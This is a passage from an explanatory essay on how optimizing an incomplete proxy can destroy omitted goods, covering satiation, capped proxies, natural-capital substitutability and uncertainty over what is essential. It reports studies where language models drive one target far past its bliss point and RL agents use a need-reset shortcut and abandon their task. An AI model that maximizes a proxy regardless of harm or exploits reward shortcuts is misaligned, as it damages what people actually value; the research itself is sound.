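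Moorhouse and MacAskill offer some evidence from individual lives. They suggest that someone with good relationships, money and physical health but severe depression may have wellbeing much closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. This seems plausible, but a median life is still worth a good deal, so the example fits a sum with a large weight on mental health, or mild complementarity, at least as well as it fits a product with a factor near zero.

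Many of the other examples concern disagreement between moral views. A future full of blissful "happiness machines" loses no value if only conscious experience matters, but it loses almost all value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. This disagreement is a reason to be unsure which attributes belong in true utility, but it doesn't show that the attributes within any one view multiply together.

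Their claim is also weaker than Yudkowsky's in one respect. They measure value against the best feasible future, and they accept that a future far below it might still be wonderful in absolute terms. So if they are right, an incomplete objective could lead to a future far worse than the best feasible one but still leave people much better off than they are now.

### The case that most of the worth survives

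Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe the opposing view, which they call "easygoing liberalism". On this view, abundance and freedom are enough for a mostly great future, because what matters is that people can live the lives they want. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War and environmental destruction have ended, and there is little suffering among animals or artificial beings. Even if this world lacked something, such as a particular art form or an even larger population, it would seem odd to call it nearly worthless.

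They find this intuition natural but argue against it, and some of their arguments don't involve a product. Suppose each region of space adds its own value to the total, so that utility is a sum. The best use of a region's resources might still be worth many times more than a typical use, and a future that omits the best use would then lose most of the achievable value. The omitted attribute has most of the weight in the earlier bound, so the bound gives little reassurance.

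Some views put one limit on the value of all good things and a separate limit on the harm of all bad things, then add the two. Suppose G star systems' worth of good things has a value of G/(G + 1), and B star systems' worth of bad things subtracts B/(B + 1). A civilization that fills a million star systems with good things has a value of almost 1. If one of the million contains bad things instead, the value falls to about 0.5. The bound for sums still holds, since bad things can never subtract more than 1, but a one-in-a-million flaw does half of that maximum damage.

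Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of moral views is easygoing, partly because they measure success against a civilization that controls billions of galaxies. Someone deciding whether to use a particular optimizer could compare the result with life today instead, accept much of their argument, and still expect that omitting one attribute from the proxy would leave most of what people now value intact.

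### Judgements that would tell the two apart

The most direct test is to set the disputed attribute to zero and check whether anything else still matters. For novelty, this means comparing two futures that each repeat one experience forever, a mild pleasure in the first and the best experience possible in the second. If novelty multiplies everything else, the two futures are equally worthless. Anyone who thinks the second is better, even slightly, rejects a pure product, although they may still think that repetition destroys most of the value. The test involves no gambles, so attitudes to risk can't distort the answer.

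We can measure how much of the value survives on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, which gives extinction a value of 0. On this scale, a future is less than half as good as a near-best one if people should prefer a 50% chance of the near-best future and a 50% chance of extinction to having the lesser future for certain. In the example with ten attributes, suppose nine are at 1, novelty is at 0, and extinction sets all ten to 0.

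| Form of true utility | Value without novelty | Chance of the complete future that would justify risking extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | More than 90% |
| Multiplicative with k = 1,000 | 0.50 | More than 50% |
| Pure product | 0 | Any chance above zero |

Few people would risk almost certain extinction to escape a future that lacks only novelty, which counts against the pure product. But intuitions about such gambles may not be reliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion seems bizarre when stated as a gamble. They suggest that people overrate futures that seem within reach because they often believe one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. Novelty at exactly zero is also hard to imagine, and someone who pictures even a little variety is judging a different case.

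Evidence from ordinary levels of the attributes is easier to collect. Halving y halves the value of any improvement in x if utility is a product, but doesn't change that value if utility is a sum. Someone could therefore test whether greater freedom is worth less to people in poor health than to people in good health. Economists ask a similar question about whether manufactured goods can replace natural ones.

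But such evidence may not reveal what happens near zero. Suppose utility is x(y + 0.1)/1.1 instead of xy. When y falls from 1 to 0.5, improvements in x keep 55 percent of their value, compared with 50 percent if utility is xy, a difference that would be hard to detect. When y reaches zero, they keep 9 percent instead of nothing. Enough x could then make up for losing y entirely, which is impossible if utility is xy.

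## Checking for satiation

In most of the examples so far, more of any attribute always increases true utility, even if the gain keeps shrinking, but many real wants have a limit. Once every lamp in a house has a bulb and there are a few spares, another bulb is useless. *Satiation* means true utility stops rising as an attribute grows, and the *bliss point* is the amount beyond which more adds nothing or does harm.

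The term "Bliss" comes from economics. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and used "Bliss" for the highest rate of enjoyment the nation could obtain. As *The Ramsey Exercise* explains, this let him compare futures that never end, because total utility over all future generations may be infinite while the total shortfall from Bliss can be finite. In Ramsey's illustration, raising a family's yearly income from £150 to £200 adds as much utility as raising it from £2,000 to £5,000, the income at which the family reaches Bliss.

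Ramsey gives two reasons why enjoyment might stop rising as a nation accumulates capital. More capital might no longer increase income or leisure, or people might already enjoy life as much as they conceivably could. Only the second is satiation, since the first is a limit on production. Ramsey also uses the name "Bliss" for cases where enjoyment keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility strictly increases in every attribute, which allows such a limit but excludes bliss points.

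### Where satiation can occur

True utility can satiate in the proxy attribute or in the omitted attribute, and the proxy itself can stop rising. These three cases have very different effects.

Suppose we have 100 units to divide between x and y, and true utility is min(x, 40) + min(y, 40), so people want 40 units of each and no more. The status quo is (30, 30), where true utility is 60 and 40 units are unused. The optimizer maximizes x as its proxy and uses the spare units before it takes any from y.

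| x | y | Unused | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The first 10 units are an improvement, the next 30 benefit no one, and the last 30 are taken from y. The final utility is 20 below the status quo and 40 below the optimum of 80, which people could have reached with 20 units left over.

We can cap one attribute at a time to see which kind of satiation causes the harm. Each row of the next table uses the same starting point, proxy and constraint.

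| Which attributes satiate at 40 | True utility at (30, 30) | At (70, 30) | At (100, 0) | Best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only y, the omitted attribute | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only x, the proxy attribute | 60 | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 60 | 70 | 40 | 80 |

Maximizing x does harm when x satiates but not otherwise, because without satiation each unit moved from y to x is worth at least as much as before. Satiation in y can help a little, since an optimizer can take any y above 40 without lowering true utility. From a status quo of (20, 80), for example, true utility rises from 60 to 80 and stays there until y drops below 40.

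So an optimizer whose proxy keeps rising with x will keep adding x even after people have enough of it. More resources don't help either. With 1,000 units instead of 100, 8 percent of the budget would be enough to give people everything they want, but the optimizer would still end with all 1,000 units in x and a true utility of 40. The extra resources would only delay the damage, because y would stay at 30 until x reached 970.

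Satiation also doesn't limit the loss. The capped function still meets the compactness condition, since any given utility level requires a minimum amount of both x and y, and the budget then limits how large either can be. The harmful half of Theorem 2 therefore still applies, even though true utility is no longer strictly increasing. If y could go below zero, as a bank balance can, an optimizer able to push it to −100 would end at (200, −100), with a true utility of −60. Without the caps, the same exchange would not have lowered true utility.

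### Capping the proxy

If the proxy is min(x, 40), it stops rising where people stop benefiting from more x. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because the proxy is not strictly increasing. Taking a unit from y still frees resources, but they can't raise the proxy once x has reached 40.

The optimizer's final state now depends on how it treats changes that don't affect its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a state *efficiently reachable* if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy value while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value, and at least one strictly closer. From (30, 30), the only such state with the highest proxy value is (40, 30). An optimizer that makes no unnecessary changes stops there, with a true utility of 70. A destructive optimizer might end at (40, 0), where the proxy is just as high but true utility is 40, the same as with the uncapped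 proxy. This is possible because the cap removes the reason to take resources from y without adding a reason to protect it.

The cap doesn't have to be exact if the optimizer wastes nothing. Any cap on x from 40 to 70 gives a true utility of 70, because the excess comes out of unused resources. A cap of 80 brings true utility back to 60, and a cap of 100 is no better than having no cap.

Uncertainty can undo much of this benefit. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an accident will destroy 50 units of x after the optimizer has finished. An optimizer that maximizes the expected value of min(x, 40) will then raise x to 90, so that 40 units remain if the accident happens.

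| Final state before any accident | Expected proxy value | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| (70, 30) | 39.8 | 69.8 |
| (90, 10) | 40 | 50 |

The reserve raises the expected proxy value by 0.2 and leaves people with 20 fewer units of y. Any smaller, nonzero chance of an accident would lead to the same result. A cap on the proxy is therefore most reliable when the optimizer can be certain that it has reached the cap, or when something else limits what it may do to y.

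### When too much is harmful

For some attributes, going past the bliss point makes things worse. A room can be too hot, and a medicine that cures at one dose can kill at ten times as much. If less of an attribute is always better, as with pollution, we can reverse the sign and measure cleanliness instead. That doesn't work for temperature, because both too little and too much are bad.

Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, and let true utility be −(x − 20)². The room starts at 15 degrees, where true utility is −25. Someone who has only ever been cold in the room gives the optimizer x as a proxy for true utility.

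| Highest temperature the heating can reach | True utility at the end | Loss against the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −4 | −21 (a gain) |
| 20 | 0 | −25 (a gain) |
| 25 | −25 | 0 |
| 40 | −400 | 375 |
| 100 | −6,400 | 6,375 |

True utility depends only on x, so the proxy omits no attribute. The proxy also ranks every temperature up to 20 degrees correctly. Yet the loss grows without limit as the heating becomes more powerful. The loss here depends on how high x can go, rather than on how low y can go as in the running example, so a larger supply of resources makes the outcome worse.

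Replacing temperature with closeness to 20 degrees, of which more is always better, would not make this case fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The proxy would no longer fit, because it scores 15 and 25 degrees differently even though they are equally close to 20.

A cap on the proxy has to be more accurate here than in the two-attribute example. A cap of 20 leads to the best temperature, but a cap above 25 leaves people worse off than they started, even if heating is free and nothing else suffers.

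The quadratic function is a simple version of a standard model of *homeostasis*, the process by which animals regulate hunger or body temperature. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes the model as minimizing "drive", which is the distance between an animal's internal state and a stable state, raised to some power. Squaring the distance gives the quadratic function. The paper also considers penalizing deviations in only one direction. If the penalty applies only to shortages, excess is harmless and the result is plain satiation.

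The quadratic has no lower bound, but a dose ten times the lethal one is no worse for the patient than the lethal dose itself. The curve therefore reasonably describes a medicine's utility only up to the lethal dose.

### Language models with targets to hold

Even if an objective states the bliss point correctly and penalizes any excess, an AI system may not hold the target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

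In the simplest task, the model controls one number, which stands for something like the level of food in a body. At each step, the model chooses how much to consume, which raises the level. The level then changes by a random amount between −5 and 3, so a model that overshoots can wait for it to drift down. Each unit consumed earns one point. If the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points per unit of deviation at each step. Another task has two such levels, each with a target of 100. The supply of both goods is unlimited, so they don't compete.

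The models saw the full history of their actions and received each kind of reward separately, so their feedback was complete. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps. Both models mostly succeeded with one target, but with two targets they often controlled the levels well at first and then drove one of them far above its target. The table describes three of the GPT-4o mini runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to illustrate the problem.

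| Run | Start of the lasting rise in B | Final level of A, relative to target | Final level of B, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 2 | Step 67 | 3 above | 131 above |
| Trial 4 | Step 42 | 5 above | 227 above |
| Trial 6 | Step 8, faster from step 31 | 3 above | 10,978 above |

In trial 6, the model consumed 20 units of B at one step, then 25, 30 and 35. Its consumption kept rising, with a few interruptions, and reached 325 units by step 99. Those 325 units earned it 325 points, but by then it was losing more than 100,000 points per step because of the excess.

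A related task tests diminishing returns instead of targets. The model divides 10 units per step between two totals, and its reward depends on the logarithm of each, with a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154 units. The imbalance penalty at the final step was 460 points, more than the roughly 254 points earned from harvesting in the entire run. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but didn't prevent every failure.

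Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the best action for the stated rewards was also the desired one, so a competent optimizer would have held the targets. An incomplete proxy therefore didn't cause these failures, although they look like the result of one. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that the models default to maximizing when they are uncertain, perhaps because their training added up different rewards linearly, and that the models continue the pattern of their recent actions. Increases of exactly five units per step seem to fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

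The results also don't show how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their raw data but report no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a forum post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue that averages would hide the failures, which start at different steps and affect different targets. That is a good reason to look at individual runs, but they could still have counted the failures. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

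### A capped reward that the agent can fill itself

Pihlakas argues in the post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that goals with a target range are safer than open-ended ones, because they lower the stakes of each objective and reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a limit on a reward stops an agent from exploiting it.

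The agents used reinforcement learning to learn to solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They also had three artificial needs, which they could relieve by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. Drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs. At each step the agents received the drop in drive as a reward, in addition to the reward for solving the puzzle.

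Over an episode, this reward adds up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from this reward. Solving the door puzzle quickly earns more than 0.96 from the task alone.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Agents learned to solve the door puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second puzzle, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none.

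With the limit on the reward, abandoning the puzzle was never the best policy. Metoyer calculated the returns for 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that the best approach was to reset the needs once or twice and then solve the puzzle. But the agents didn't learn this, and they kept choosing actions almost at random. The limit restricted how much they could gain by resetting their needs, but not how much of the task they would leave undone.

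In one set of door-puzzle runs, agents with only the task reward succeeded 11 times out of 20, while agents that also had needs they could reset succeeded once out of 20. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents with needs succeeded in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they succeeded in only 3 of 20. The experiments cover one learning algorithm and two small puzzles, so the right penalty for another system could be quite different.

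## Judging whether an omitted good is essential: the case of natural capital

The harm an incomplete proxy can do depends on whether more of the goods it includes could make up for losing those it omits. Environmental economists have argued for more than fifty years about the case where the omitted good is nature.

*Natural capital* is the stock of natural assets that benefit people, such as forests, soils, fisheries and a stable climate. The benefits, which range from clean water to the pleasure of a walk in the woods, are called *ecosystem services*. *Produced capital* consists of machines, buildings and roads.

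### Weak and strong sustainability

Under *weak sustainability*, a society must keep the total value of its capital from falling, so it may cut down a forest if it invests the proceeds in something worth at least as much. The economists Robert Solow and John Hartwick developed much of the theory behind this view.

*Strong sustainability* requires a society to keep some natural capital intact, however much produced capital it builds. Its best-known defender, Herman Daly, argued that the two kinds of capital usually work together and seldom replace each other. For example, more fishing boats don't increase the catch if too few fish are left. Wilfred Beckerman objected in the 1990s that a strict duty to preserve nature would be immoral where the same resources could relieve severe poverty.

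The two views differ less than they seem to if prices reflect scarcity. If the value of a wetland rises steeply as wetlands become rare, draining the last one lowers the total value of capital, so weak sustainability forbids it too. If the price stays fixed, weak sustainability works like linear utility, and a society can trade away every wetland as long as each sale brings in enough. Most ecosystem services have no market price, so economists must estimate one. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, point out that many measures of wealth treat nature as largely replaceable, and some as perfectly replaceable, often without stating this assumption.

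### Essential resources and Solow's condition

Dasgupta and Heal formalized the question in 1974 by calling a resource *essential* if an economy can produce nothing without it. Whether a resource is essential depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of one input rises by 1 percent relative to the other, producers use about σ percent less of it relative to the other.

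Suppose σ is the same at all levels of capital K and resource use R.

- If σ is above 1, capital alone can produce something, so the resource is not essential.
- If σ is below 1, the resource is essential, and each unit of it supports only a limited amount of output. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, output is 2KR/(K + R), which never exceeds 2R. A finite stock then yields a finite total output over all time, so consumption must eventually fall towards zero.
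- If σ is exactly 1, output has the form K^α R^β. The resource is still essential, but enough capital can raise the output from each unit of it without limit.

Solow studied the last case in 1974 and found that an economy with a finite stock of the resource can keep consumption constant forever if α is greater than β. He assumed that capital never wears out, the population is constant and technology doesn't improve.

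We can see why by following an economy that keeps its output constant at Y.

1. Each year it invests βY, which is the resource's share of output, and consumes the rest. (Hartwick later showed that investing exactly this share keeps consumption constant, and the rule now has his name.) Capital therefore grows by the same amount every year.
2. With more capital, the same output requires less of the resource. The amount needed is R = Y^(1/β)/K^(α/β).
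3. Since capital grows in proportion to time, annual resource use eventually shrinks like 1/t^(α/β). The total over all time is finite only if α/β is greater than 1.

Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital and 500 units of the resource. It can produce 10 units a year forever, investing 2 and consuming 8.

| Year | Capital | Resource used per year | Resource left |
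|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 450 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 4,950 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 5 |

The resource never runs out, and people are never worse off. An essential resource can therefore shrink towards zero without ruining anyone, as long as ever smaller amounts are enough.

The economy can't do this if the exponents are swapped, so that α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. A hundredfold increase in capital reduces the annual need for the resource only tenfold. The amounts needed over all future years add up to infinity, and no other pattern of saving avoids the problem.

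In a competitive economy, α and β are the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and of the resource. These shares include only what markets pay for, so a wetland that prevents floods for free has a share of zero, however much production depends on it. Capital earns much more than natural resources do in most countries, but that doesn't show that Solow's condition is easy to meet.

Solow's economy also depends on capital growing without limit. True utility in the running example is the logarithm of Solow's production function with both exponents equal to ½, so y is essential there too. But x and y share a fixed budget, so x can't keep growing to make up for a shrinking y.

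### Objections to Solow's result

Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) emphasize how much the constant decay of produced capital damages Solow's result. If 1 percent of capital wears out each year, then in year 450 of the table, replacing the 10 units lost from a stock of 1,000 would take all 10 units of output and leave nothing to consume. They also note that later versions of the model allow constant consumption per person even with some kinds of population growth, though steady percentage growth is too fast unless technology also improves.

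A second objection comes from physics. The economy in the table gets one unit of output from each unit of resource at the start and 10,000 by year 4,950. Daly and the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that this is impossible, because goods and machines consist of matter and take energy to make. Suppose each unit of output needs at least 0.1 units of the resource, so that producing 10 units a year takes at least 1 unit of resource a year. The economy reaches this limit after about 108 years, with 158 units of the resource left. These last another 158 years, however much capital the economy adds.

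One reply is that output is measured by value rather than weight, and a song can be worth more than a tonne of steel. This lowers the minimum resource input, but Solow's result holds only if that minimum is zero. A stronger reply is that a renewable source such as sunlight could replace the exhaustible resource, which works if the flow is large enough.

Solow's resource is like oil, which is useful only after extraction, and the last barrel is as good as the first. A forest or fishery, by contrast, provides many of its services by staying in place, and it may collapse once little of it is left. If the 500 units were a living stock that collapsed below 50, the path in the table would end in year 450. A living stock also regrows, though, so people could live off the growth indefinitely if they stopped depleting the stock in time. Some collapses are irreversible, so a society that replaces its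 wetlands with flood walls may be unable to restore the wetlands if the walls prove inadequate.

### Looking for critical natural capital

Most defenders of strong sustainability want to protect *critical natural capital* rather than all of nature. Critical natural capital is the part of nature that performs important functions and that nothing else can replace. The ozone layer almost certainly qualifies, while paving over a meadow may be a loss without destroying anything critical.

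In 2003, Paul Ekins and colleagues published a framework for identifying critical natural capital that starts from functions rather than assets. For each function, such as supplying fresh water, the analyst works out which natural assets provide it, what standard they must meet to keep providing it and how far current conditions fall short. At the global scale, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for nine processes in 2009, including climate change and the loss of biodiversity. In a 2023 update, researchers concluded that humanity had crossed six of these *planetary boundaries*. Researchers set each boundary at the safe end of the range in which a threshold might lie, so crossing one raises the risk of collapse but does not make it certain.

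Governments make a similar judgement when they assess public projects. Dutch guidance assumes by default that ecosystem services become 1 percent more valuable each year relative to market goods. Drupp and colleagues note that officials may use a different figure for a service they judge impossible to replace, which leaves officials to decide what counts as critical natural capital.

Scale complicates that decision because a good can be replaceable in each separate case but not in total. One town can lose its lake and send swimmers to the next town's lake, but this stops working if every town does the same.

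### How far manufactured goods replace ecosystem services

The elasticity of substitution applies to people's preferences as well as to production. In preferences, it describes how easily manufactured goods make up for lost ecosystem services in true utility. If it is above 1, enough manufactured goods could in principle make up for the complete loss of a service, but if it is 1 or below, no amount could.

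Economists usually infer this elasticity from surveys, by looking at how willingness to pay changes with income. If σ is constant, the most that people would pay for a little more of an ecosystem service is proportional to

(manufactured goods / ecosystem services)^(1/σ).

Suppose people's incomes rise by 10 percent while the environment stays the same. If they would then pay about 6 percent more for a service, 1/σ is about 0.6. When the service has good substitutes, the amount people would pay rises only slightly, because richer people can buy other things that serve them nearly as well.

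Drupp and colleagues applied this method to 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 surveys in 74 countries. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in income raises willingness to pay by 0.59 percent. This corresponds to a σ of 1.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.38 to 2.22. On this estimate, ecosystem services are replaceable, though not easily.

The average hides a lot of variation.

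| Group of surveys | Effect of a 1 percent rise in income on willingness to pay | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 percent | 1.70 |
| Asia | 0.28 percent | 3.6 |
| Europe | 0.82 percent | 1.2 |
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 percent | 2.3 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 percent | 1.1 |
| Quarter with the lowest incomes | 0.67 percent | 1.5 |
| Quarter with the highest incomes | 1.91 percent | 0.5 |

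The figure for the highest incomes is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54, but it falls on the other side of the dividing line. If it is right, the goods that people replace least easily are the ones they come to care about as they get richer. The surveys also asked mostly about small local projects and hypothetical payments, and Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about such projects may not carry over to the whole planet.

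*Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods* (Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller, 2025) estimates a σ of about 2 for all the species in its data taken together, but only 0.88 for critically endangered species. Critically endangered species therefore seem to be essential, in that other goods can't make up for their loss. This suggests that a constant σ is the wrong model, and Conte and colleagues conclude that the utility functions in many policy models cannot reproduce the pattern. *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that people need a minimum amount of ecosystem services. Under that assumption, the elasticity starts at about 2 and declines as those services become scarce.

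A more direct method gives a very different answer. In *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024) asked more than 2,000 Germans to divide budgets between income and donations for planting trees. The price of a tree varied between decisions. Some participants made real choices and others hypothetical ones, and the income went either to the participants or to the public. Nearly 1,500 chose consistently enough for the researchers to estimate each person's σ.

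The median was about 0.4, and the middle half of the estimates ran from about 0.1 to 1. When the price of a tree doubles, someone with a σ of 0.4 reduces the number of trees, relative to the income they keep, by 24 percent, compared with 69 percent for someone with a σ of 1.70. The results differed little between real and hypothetical choices. The 2026 version of the study, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature*, reports essentially the same median and a long tail of people who treat the two goods as barely substitutable.

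The gap may arise partly because the surveys compare groups with different incomes, while the experiment tracks each participant's response to a changing price. A participant who feels a duty to plant ten trees, whatever they cost, will appear to find trees irreplaceable. If survey respondents name a customary sum whatever their income, nature will look easier to replace than it is. Neither method is obviously the right one, and they give different answers about whether forest services are essential.

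To see how much depends on σ, suppose people start with 50 units each of manufactured goods and ecosystem services, with equal weights. The next table shows the amount of manufactured goods they would need to stay equally well off when ecosystem services decline.

| Ecosystem services left | σ = 1.70 (survey average) | σ = 1 (running example) | σ = 0.88 (critically endangered species) | σ = 0.4 (tree-planting experiment) |
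|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| 5 | 160 | 500 | 1,440 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 223 | 5,000 | About 120 million | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 269 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

We can learn little about the near-total loss of nature from estimates made while it is still plentiful, because the first three columns barely differ at 40 units and diverge only at levels where nobody has observed people's choices.

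### GDP as an incomplete proxy

Gross domestic product measures the value of what a country produces in a year. If a country fells a forest and sells the timber, the sale raises GDP, and nobody subtracts the value of the lost forest. The economist Partha Dasgupta made this a central criticism in *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review for the UK Treasury. The review reports estimates that between 1992 and 2014 produced capital per person doubled worldwide, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 percent. It recommends judging progress by *inclusive wealth*, the combined value of produced, human and natural capital.

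Drupp and colleagues find a similar divergence in more recent data. From 1993 to 2016, world GDP per person grew by 1.82 percent a year, while their index of ecosystem services fell by 1.01 percent a year. The index is rough because it is a simple average of five trends, which range from a decline of 0.11 percent a year for forest area to 2.84 percent for the Living Planet Index, a measure of wildlife populations. A small share of species accounts for much of the decline in the Living Planet Index.

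These figures fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only loosely. Farms and forests compete for land, so pursuing GDP puts some pressure on natural capital, the omitted attribute. But no government maximizes GDP alone, and GDP itself depends on nature. Polluted air makes workers less productive, and dead soil grows no crops. An optimizer of GDP would therefore have a reason to protect natural capital, but only as far as production needs it, so a rare orchid with no commercial use would get no protection.

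Official statistics have begun to include natural capital. The United Nations adopted a standard for ecosystem accounts in 2021. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, so depletion now lowers net domestic product. This change does not affect GDP, and most unpriced ecosystem services remain outside the main accounts.

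Including nature in the accounts doesn't settle how easily other goods can replace it. The World Bank's 2021 wealth accounts include the benefits of forests other than timber, but they assume that a hectare will be worth the same in every one of the next hundred years. In effect, this treats forests as perfectly replaceable. *Relative Price Changes of Ecosystem Services*, a study of Germany, explains why their value should rise instead: if ecosystem services grow more slowly than market goods and are imperfect substitutes for them, they become relatively more valuable. The yearly increase is approximately

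(1/σ) × (growth of market goods − growth of ecosystem services).

The relative value of ecosystem services as a whole rises by 0.59 × (1.82 + 1.01), or about 1.7 percent a year, and so doubles in about 42 years. For forests, which are declining more slowly, the rate is about 1.3 percent.

| Assumption about forest services | Increase in their value compared with the World Bank's figure |
|---|---|
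| Perfect substitutes | 0 |
| σ = 1.5 (the survey estimate for forests) | 40 percent |
| σ = 1 | 72 percent |
| σ = 0.5 | About 280 percent |

The 40 percent correction has a confidence interval of 20 to 65 percent and would raise the World Bank's total for all natural capital by only about 5 percent. The median σ of 0.4 from the tree-planting experiment would imply a far larger correction.

An optimizer that maximized total wealth at fixed prices could still destroy an essential good. Suppose the accounts value a unit of forest at 2 and a unit of produced capital at 1, and clearing one unit of forest makes room for 3 units of produced capital. Clearing each unit, including the last, then raises measured wealth by 1. Although this proxy depends on every attribute, it keeps the optimizer from clearing all the forest only if the price of forest rises above 3 as forest becomes scarce.

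### Questions to ask of any omitted good

The dispute over natural capital suggests several questions for other cases, such as community well-being in the content-recommendation example.

1. Do people value the good for itself, or only for what it helps to produce? If well-being matters only because unhappy users leave, the proxy may protect some of it through revenue. If it matters in itself, revenue gives it too little weight.
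2. Is a tiny amount enough if there is plenty of everything else? Solow's economy survives on traces of its resource, but a community may not survive on traces of trust.
3. Can the replacement keep growing, and does it wear out? A fixed supply of attention rules out the endless accumulation that Solow's result requires.
4. Is there a level below which the good collapses, and could people restore it afterwards?
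5. Does the replacement work only because the good still exists elsewhere? People who leave one damaged forum can join another until the same optimizer runs them all.
6. How low had the good fallen when anyone last observed people's choices about it? If users have only ever given up a little well-being for better recommendations, those choices are compatible with every column of the table of substitutes.

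## Estimating expected loss when it is uncertain what is essential

People may have to decide how much of an omitted good to keep even if past choices can't show whether it is essential. They can give each possibility a probability and compare the expected utilities of keeping different amounts.

### Two hypotheses about one attribute

Suppose we are unsure about true utility in the running example. With probability p, y is essential and true utility is ½ ln x + ½ ln y. Otherwise y doesn't matter at all and true utility is ln x. Expected utility is then

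p(½ ln x + ½ ln y) + (1 − p) ln x = (1 − p/2) ln x + (p/2) ln y.

A weighted sum of logarithms like this is highest when each attribute's share of the budget equals its weight. The best way to divide 100 units is therefore y = 50p and x = 100 − 50p. At p = 0.1, this means keeping 5 units of y. If y turns out not to matter, keeping them lowers utility by ln 100 − ln 95, or about 0.05.

If an optimizer maximizes x instead, it lowers y to its floor. For any p above zero, (p/2) ln y falls without limit as that floor approaches zero, so the expected loss grows without limit.

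This limit can be irrelevant until y is extremely small. Suppose p is 0.01 and the world starts at (20, 80). Raising x to almost 100 adds 1.60 to expected utility. Each tenfold cut in y subtracts only 0.0115, so it takes about 139 such cuts to cancel the gain. Maximizing x therefore raises expected utility unless y can fall below about 10⁻¹³⁷. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no physical stock can shrink that far without disappearing.

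The result changes if utility is steeper near zero. The last column of the next table replaces the first hypothesis with −½/x − ½/y.

| Probability that y is essential | Break-even floor with ½ ln x + ½ ln y | Break-even floor with −½/x − ½/y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.03 |
| 1% | 10⁻¹³⁷ | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹³⁹⁵ | 0.0003 |

With the steeper function, the break-even floor is roughly proportional to the probability that y is essential, so even a 1 percent chance can matter in practice. Under both functions, the expected loss grows without bound as the floor approaches zero, but they lead to opposite conclusions about an actual floor of, say, 0.001.

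### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

These calculations add up utilities from different hypotheses, which requires a common unit. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. If y is essential, 5 ln x + 5 ln y describes people's preferences just as well as ½ ln x + ½ ln y. At p = 0.1, using the first function instead of the second raises the best amount of y from 5 to 26. Dividing the second function by ten lowers the best amount to about 0.5.

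Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, points out that subtracting one utility function from another doesn't give well-defined preferences if we know the two functions only up to their units and zero points. Changing the unit of one function can change how the difference ranks outcomes.

One way to fix the unit of utility is to find a change that should be equally valuable under both hypotheses. With the original functions, doubling both attributes is such a change, because it adds ln 2 under either hypothesis. We could instead assume that one more unit of x is worth the same under both hypotheses at the status quo. We would then have to double the first function, which would raise the best amount of y at p = 0.1 from 5 to 9. Neither assumption is obviously better.

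Another method is to rescale each function so that its value is 0 in the worst feasible state and 1 in the best. This treats the hypotheses equally in one sense, but it also caps every loss at 1. The convention rules out unlimited loss without any evidence about how bad losing y would be.

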